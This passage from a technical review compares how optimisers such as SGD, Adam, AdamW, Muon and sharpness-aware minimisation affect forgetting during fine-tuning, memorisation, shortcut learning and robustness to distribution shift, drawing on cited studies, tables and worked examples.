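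Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, studied this trade-off more systematically. They pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, instruction following and code. They compared many learning rates and stopping points for each optimiser rather than choosing one model. For a given level of performance on the new task, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser always caused the least forgetting. AdamW was also best for Llama 2-7B.

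Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same gain. None of the models was pretrained with SGD, so we can't tell whether SGD generally causes more forgetting or did so here because it differed from the pretraining optimiser.

The proposed explanation is that optimisers leave different patterns in a network's activations, the values that pass between layers. In the GPT-2 models, AdamW produced sparser activations than Muon, with more of their size in a few entries. Liu and colleagues approximate the rise in the pretraining loss as

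$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W\,x\|^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights and $x$ is the layer's input on pretraining data. Forgetting is small when the change has little effect on typical old inputs. They prove that an optimiser of the same family comes within a constant factor of the least possible forgetting, but only under strong assumptions about how pretraining shapes the activations.

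Qu and colleagues found that LoRA reduced forgetting at the learning rates that performed best on the new task. Liu and colleagues found the same when they chose learning rates that way, but when they also considered lower rates, full fine-tuning with the matching optimiser could always learn at least as much as LoRA while forgetting less.

### Patterns and memorisation in text

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of optimiser affects how readily a model memorises text. They trained language models on a mix of ordinary passages and passages whose tokens they had shuffled. A model can use the patterns of language to learn the ordinary text, but it has to memorise the shuffled text. The table shows how accurately the models completed training passages when given 128 tokens of context.

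| Optimiser | Ordinary text, next token | Shuffled text, next token | Ordinary text, next 8 tokens | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 60.3% | 2.310 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 49.8% | 1.440 |
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 1.143 |

All three optimisers learned ordinary text before shuffled text, a simplicity bias in the order of learning. This bias was strongest with SGD, while Muon began memorising shuffled text earliest. The result resembles the synthetic tasks, in which SGD learned shared structure and Muon memorised separate cases. But the experiment tests the models on training passages, so it does not show which would predict new text best. The optimisers also ended at very different training losses, so some of SGD's lower memorisation may reflect slower progress in training.

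Liu and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain why Muon's early advantage shrank in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, their Muon-pretrained GPT-2 had a lower loss than the AdamW version on all three new tasks. After each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it, Muon was still clearly better on instruction following, but only slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics.

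### Models between AdamW and Muon solutions

Combining the solutions of two optimisers may improve performance under distribution shift. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters using AdamW and Muon, and looked for a low-loss path between the models' weights.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually works badly, because the networks can store the same function with their neurons in a different order. The researchers therefore aligned the networks first, then joined them by two straight segments and trained the point where the segments met. Each position on this path gives the weights of a new model.

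The loss stayed close to the weighted average of the two original models' losses on text like the training data, but fell below that average on text from a different source. It fell below the average for models trained on Wikipedia text and tested on stories, for the reverse, and for other pairs of datasets.

Even with this result, an intermediate model can be worse than the better of the two originals. For example, if the originals have losses of 5.0 and 4.6, a model halfway between them with a loss of 4.7 is below their average of 4.8 but above 4.6. The benefit may not depend on using two optimisers, because averaging networks trained with the same optimiser can also improve accuracy. Training the bend in the path might contribute too.

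### What remains untested at scale

No published study appears to have pretrained language models of current size with different optimisers and compared how much they rely on shortcuts. The largest comparison of SGD and Adam above used 1 billion parameters and did not test distribution shift. The fine-tuning studies reached 7 billion parameters, with some results at 13 billion, but those models had all been pretrained with Adam.

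Developers have used Muon to pretrain models with up to a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2. To isolate the effect of the optimiser, they would also need to train the same architecture on the same data with Adam. The evidence on SGD is mixed even for small transformers, because SGD's success on the cycle task disappeared when the researchers added components that language models normally use.

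The fine-tuning studies also cover only supervised training on example answers. Current language models usually go through reinforcement learning as well, and these studies do not show whether the choice of optimiser at that stage affects robustness.

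## Explanations other than simplicity

Optimisers can behave differently under distribution shift for reasons unrelated to the simplicity of the features. Researchers have proposed explanations based on noise in the training data, the sharpness of the solution, the frequencies in an image, the loss function and the amount of data. Several of these lead to predictions that do not follow from simplicity bias.

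### Noise fitting

Adam can fail on new data even when the useful feature is the simplest one available. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, prove this for inputs that imitate photographs in which only one part shows the object. Each input has two patches of $d$ coordinates:

- The signal patch has +1 or −1 in its first coordinate, depending on the label, and zeros elsewhere.
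- The noise patch has Gaussian noise in $s$ randomly chosen coordinates, plus a weak copy of the signal with its sign reversed.

A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches and trains on full batches with weight decay. Both optimisers fit every training example. On new data, GD's error is close to zero and Adam's is about one half or more.

The proof depends on the signal being sparse, meaning it occupies very few coordinates. A signGD step moves every weight by $\eta$, so it can change the network's response to a pattern by $\eta$ times the pattern's L1 norm. The change from a GD step depends on the pattern's L2 norm and on how many examples share the pattern. The table gives these quantities for the paper's experiment, which had 200 training examples, $d=1000$, $s=100$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

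| Pattern | Sum of absolute values | L2 norm | Examples that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| One example's noise | about 8 | about 1 | 1 |

Under signGD, the response to the noise grows about eight times as fast as the response to the signal. Under GD, the response to the signal grows faster because all the examples contribute to it. Once Adam's network responds strongly to the noise patches, it also starts to fit the reversed copy of the signal inside them, and its weight on the signal changes sign. Adam's test error in the experiment was 88.4%, worse than guessing, while GD made no errors.

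If the same signal were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, its absolute values would add up to 10, and signGD would learn it slightly faster than the noise. The theorem also assumes that different examples have noise in different coordinates, which requires $d$ to be at least about the fourth power of the number of examples, or 1.6 billion for 200 examples. This assumption seems less important, because in the experiment each coordinate was noisy in about 20 examples and Adam still failed.

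Batch size also affects what Adam learns. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) proves that with large batches, Adam fits noise faster than it learns features. In each pass through the data, the signal can grow by up to $\eta$ at every step, while an example's noise grows mainly at the one step whose batch contains that example. With the numbers above, the noise grows by about $8\eta$ per pass, while the signal grows by at most $\eta$ with full batches and up to $20\eta$ with batches of 10. Small batches may therefore let Adam learn the signal.

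Zou and colleagues also prove that the gap vanishes in convex problems, such as linear classification, if the loss includes any L2 penalty and training runs long enough. With the penalty, the problem has only one solution, and both optimisers reach it. A small penalty would therefore remove Adam's disadvantage in the linear example of Wilson and colleagues. The proof does not cover AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from the loss.

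Noise fitting concerns ordinary test error, not distribution shift, but Adam's tendency to fit patterns spread across many coordinates may also explain why it relied less than SGD on a small coloured patch. Simplicity bias predicts that SGD will do worse when the core feature is complex, whereas noise fitting predicts that Adam will do worse when the core feature occupies few coordinates and the noise occupies many, even if the core feature is simple.

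### Sharp and flat minima

A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they do not. Many researchers expect flat minima to be more robust, because a shift in the data changes the loss function slightly. Several studies have found that adaptive optimisers reach sharper minima than SGD.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, offer a reason. Because GD takes steps of finite size, it follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss,

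$$L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|_2^2,$$

which penalises large gradients. For full-batch Adam with a small $\epsilon$, they derive

$$L+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\|\nabla L\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. At Adam's default settings the two fractions are 19 and 1,999, so the coefficient is about −1. Adam therefore resists reducing this sum, which is also a measure of sharpness: if each weight can change by up to $r$, the loss can rise by about $r\|\nabla L\|_1$.

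When Cattaneo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam, raising $\beta_2$ increased this gradient measure and lowered test accuracy, while raising $\beta_1$ had the opposite effects. They did not test shifted data. They also note that the effect disappears late in training, when the gradients become small relative to $\epsilon$, and that it does not fully explain why Adam often generalises better than SGD on transformers.

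Setting $\beta_1=\beta_2$ separates this explanation from simplicity bias, because the two fractions in the formula then cancel and Adam no longer resists smaller gradients. Vasudeva and colleagues used equal values in most of their Gaussian experiments, and Adam still learned a bent boundary, so this effect does not cause the bend in those experiments.

Adam can reduce one kind of sharpness even if it increases others. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, show that once the training loss is small, minibatch noise makes Adam drift towards solutions that are flat by a measure that reflects how it rescales each weight's update. In diagonal linear networks whose target uses few features, this leads Adam to sparser and more accurate solutions than SGD.

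### Does flatness predict robustness?

Even if Adam's minima are sharper, they need not be less robust. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured adaptive sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when each weight is changed in proportion to its size. Unlike simpler measures, it stays the same when one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved without changing the network's output.

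Among 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the flatter ones made more errors on three shifted versions of the dataset, including one of sketches. The learning rate probably explains this. High rates led to flatter solutions but also changed more of the pretrained features, which had been robust.

Flatness was no better at predicting robustness in text models. Fifty BERT models, fine-tuned on MultiNLI and differing only in their random seeds, had error rates from 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test in which cues such as shared words are misleading. The correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04.

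Andriushchenko and colleagues also show why no single measure of sharpness can work for all data. In a diagonal linear network, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the solution's absolute weights, and another equals the largest absolute weight. The sum is a good guide when few features matter, and the largest weight is a good guide when many do. These two kinds of data also favour different optimisers.

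Sharpness is particularly unreliable for comparing optimisers. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports these values of adaptive sharpness:

| Learning rate | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.06 | 1.93 | 0.82 |
| Changed by a schedule | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Muon's solutions were the flattest with a constant learning rate and the sharpest with a schedule. In both cases, the gap between training and test accuracy was between 4 and 8 percentage points for every optimiser. With a constant learning rate, sharper solutions from the same optimiser tended to have larger gaps, but this pattern did not hold between optimisers.

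### Why sharpness-aware minimisation may help

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM helps under distribution shift because it makes the network learn features more evenly, not because its minima are flat.

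One study used a small network that computes an easy and a hard feature separately and adds them up. The uphill move mostly weakens the easy feature, since the network relies on it most. As a result, the hard feature gets larger steps than the easy one, and examples that the network classified mainly by the easy feature gain weight in the gradient.

Suppose the easy feature contributes 4 to one example's score and the hard feature contributes 1, while for a second example these contributions are reversed. Both scores are 5, so under the logistic loss SGD gives both examples a weight of 0.7%. If SAM's uphill move halves the easy feature's contributions, the weights become 4.7% and 1.1%. The first example, which the hard feature fits poorly, now counts about four times as much as the second. In the small network, imposing either effect without SAM improved the hard feature, and imposing both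 matched SAM's results.

The table shows how well each feature could be decoded from networks trained on real images. The numbers are percentage error rates after retraining the last layer on balanced data, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Core feature, SGD | Core feature, SAM | Spurious feature, SGD | Spurious feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
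| MNIST-CIFAR | 12.7 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

SAM improved the core feature in all three datasets, but in CelebA and Waterbirds it also improved the spurious feature. The results therefore do not show that SAM's original last layer would rely less on the spurious feature. Springer and colleagues compared SAM only with SGD, so we don't know whether combining it with Adam would help.

The SGD columns also give mixed support to the claim that shortcuts are usually the simple features. The digit in MNIST-CIFAR was much easier to decode than the photograph, but gender in CelebA and the background in Waterbirds were harder to decode than the core features. The networks were trained to predict hair colour and type of bird, which may have made those features easier to decode, so the comparison does not measure simplicity alone.

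### Sensitivity to high frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) found that removing more than half of these patterns from the training images hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test images. Training therefore barely constrains how a network responds to the removed patterns.

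To see how networks use these frequencies, the researchers divided the frequencies into ten bands and added noise of equal strength to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy about equally for SGD, Adam and RMSProp. As the noise moved to higher bands, it soon stopped affecting the networks trained with SGD but continued to affect those trained with Adam and RMSProp.

A linear model with three pixels shows how signGD can create this sensitivity. Suppose the training images never contain the fine pattern (1, −2, 1), and the gradient is (3, 1, −1). The dot product of the gradient and the pattern is $3-2-1=0$, so a GD step does not change the model's response to the pattern. The signs of the gradient are (1, 1, −1), and their dot product with the pattern is $1-2-1=-2$, so a signGD step does change the response. This change does not affect predictions on clean images, which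 never contain the pattern, but noise that contains it now affects the output.

In the paper's three-dimensional experiment, this raised the error under worst-case input changes by only about 15%. The differences between neural networks were larger. The table compares accuracy averaged over random noise and two kinds of deliberate alteration, and gives an upper bound on how much a change in the input can alter the output.

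| Dataset | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, Adam | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.97% | 65.64% | 3.80 | 5.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.65% | 45.25% | 40.41 | 41.87 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 69.08% | 65.60% | 22.65 | 30.45 |
| Caltech-101 | 71.42% | 55.03% | 18.53 | 26.20 |

SGD and Adam had similar accuracy on clean images, but SGD was more accurate on the altered images in all seven datasets tested. Ma and colleagues attribute this to SGD's bounds being smaller than Adam's, but the bounds do not predict the size of the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-100 the two bounds are almost equal and the gap is 10 points, while on SVHN Adam's bound is a third higher than SGD's and the gap is under 4 points.

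Simplicity bias does not predict this pattern, because the noise neither removes a shortcut nor reverses it. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had earlier shown theoretically that SGD's solution to the linear problem of Wilson and colleagues is also more robust to deliberate alterations. The evidence on vision transformers is less consistent. Ma and colleagues report that vision transformers trained with SGD were also more robust, whereas Ruan and colleagues found Adam more accurate on distorted images. The two studies used different data and alterations.

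### Cross-entropy and large margins

Networks can also learn shortcuts because of the loss function. Cross-entropy (the logistic loss when there are two classes) drives GD towards the largest margin. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that maximising the margin can favour a shortcut even when another feature predicts every label.

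Their inputs contain the label $y$ itself, a shortcut $Bz$ that usually has the same sign as the label, and many features of pure noise. Both predictive features are linear, so neither needs a more complex boundary, but the shortcut is larger by a factor of $B$. The classifier with the largest L2 margin has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

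Suppose there are 20,000 training examples, the shortcut is wrong on 10 of them, $B=100$, and there are 10,000 noise features. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared L2 norm is 1. Another classifier can give the shortcut a weight of just over 0.01 and correct the 10 exceptions by memorising their noise, which takes a tiny weight on each noise feature. Its squared norm is below 0.01. Maximising the margin therefore favours the shortcut and memorisation, even though the model has fewer weights than training examples.

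The theorem states this for when $B$ is large enough, there are enough noise features and there are few enough exceptions. The resulting classifier does no better than guessing on new examples where the shortcut is wrong. The proof concerns the L2 margin, so it applies to GD but not necessarily to Adam, which can maximise a different margin.

A classifier that gives every training example the same score has to ignore the shortcut, because using it would raise the scores of ordinary examples and lower those of the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove this for linear models with fewer weights than examples. They also design losses that discourage very large scores. The simplest adds a multiple of the squared output to cross-entropy. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. All runs used Adam.

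| Dataset | Cross-entropy | With output penalty | Cross-entropy, no group labels | With output penalty, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 67.8 |

For the last two columns, the researchers chose models without using group labels on the validation data. The penalty adds 7 to 13 points. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this gain is far larger than Adam's lead over SGD in the study by Vasudeva and colleagues, so changing the loss appears to matter more on those datasets than changing the optimiser.

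The same paper suggests that high learning rates and strong weight decay help by stopping the scores from growing too large. On CelebA, tuning these two settings improved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best model had a similar loss in every group. Barsbey and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, that high learning rates help by making a network overconfident in the shortcut. Neither study tested the two explanations against each other. Both could be right if overconfidence weakens the shortcut early in training and weight decay limits the scores later.

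### When more data helps and when it hurts

The comparison of learning to compression by Marty and colleagues can be made exact. With a given model, the total cost of compressing the labels of $N$ training examples is

$$\text{bits to describe the model}+N\times\text{bits per label given the model}.$$

They estimate the description length by adding up the network's extra loss on new examples until learning is complete. A feature that takes many examples to learn is therefore complex by this measure.

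The test images are digits with two unreliable cues. How a digit's colour relates to its label depends on where the image comes from, and a watermark in the last column of pixels identifies that source. A network that uses both the colour and the source can predict every label, but it has to memorise up to 100 watermark patterns per source. This rule may fail on images from a new source.

The table uses made-up description lengths. The bits per label assume that colour alone is right 75% of the time and the digit 85%.

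| Model | Bits to describe it | Bits per label | Cheapest when $N$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100 | 0.81 | below about 4,500 |
| Digit | 1,000 | 0.61 | about 4,500 to 6,600 |
| Colour and watermark | 5,000 | 0 | above about 6,600 |

More training data first stops networks from relying on the simple shortcut and then makes a complex one worth learning. To test the second change, Marty and colleagues used 50 watermarks per source and a digit that was right 85% of the time. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. Across all settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

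Collecting more data from the same sources can therefore make a network less robust. A preference for simple features then protects against this by delaying the switch to the complex cue. The experiments used small networks trained only with AdamW. The description length depends on how fast the optimiser learns each feature, so networks trained with SGD and Adam could switch at different dataset sizes. Comparing these sizes would test whether the choice of optimiser matters in the way this account implies.

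### Which explanations are compatible

Noise fitting and frequency sensitivity are compatible with Adam learning a wider range of features than SGD. In the theory, all three result from Adam rescaling each weight's step, which strengthens weak core features, irrelevant noise and fine patterns alike. Adam can therefore resist a planted shortcut and still be more sensitive than SGD to noise in the image.

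The explanation based on cross-entropy is compatible with these, because the loss determines how strongly training favours larger scores, while the optimiser influences which features produce them. However, it conflicts with the view that models learn shortcuts only because shortcuts need a simpler boundary, since both of the predictive features it considers are linear. The description-length account is itself a form of simplicity bias, but one in which the bias depends on the amount of data.

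Flatness is the hardest explanation to combine with the others. The ranking of the optimisers by sharpness changes with the learning-rate schedule, and flatter models can be less robust. SAM's benefits are not enough to support the flatness explanation, because feature balancing can account for them without it.
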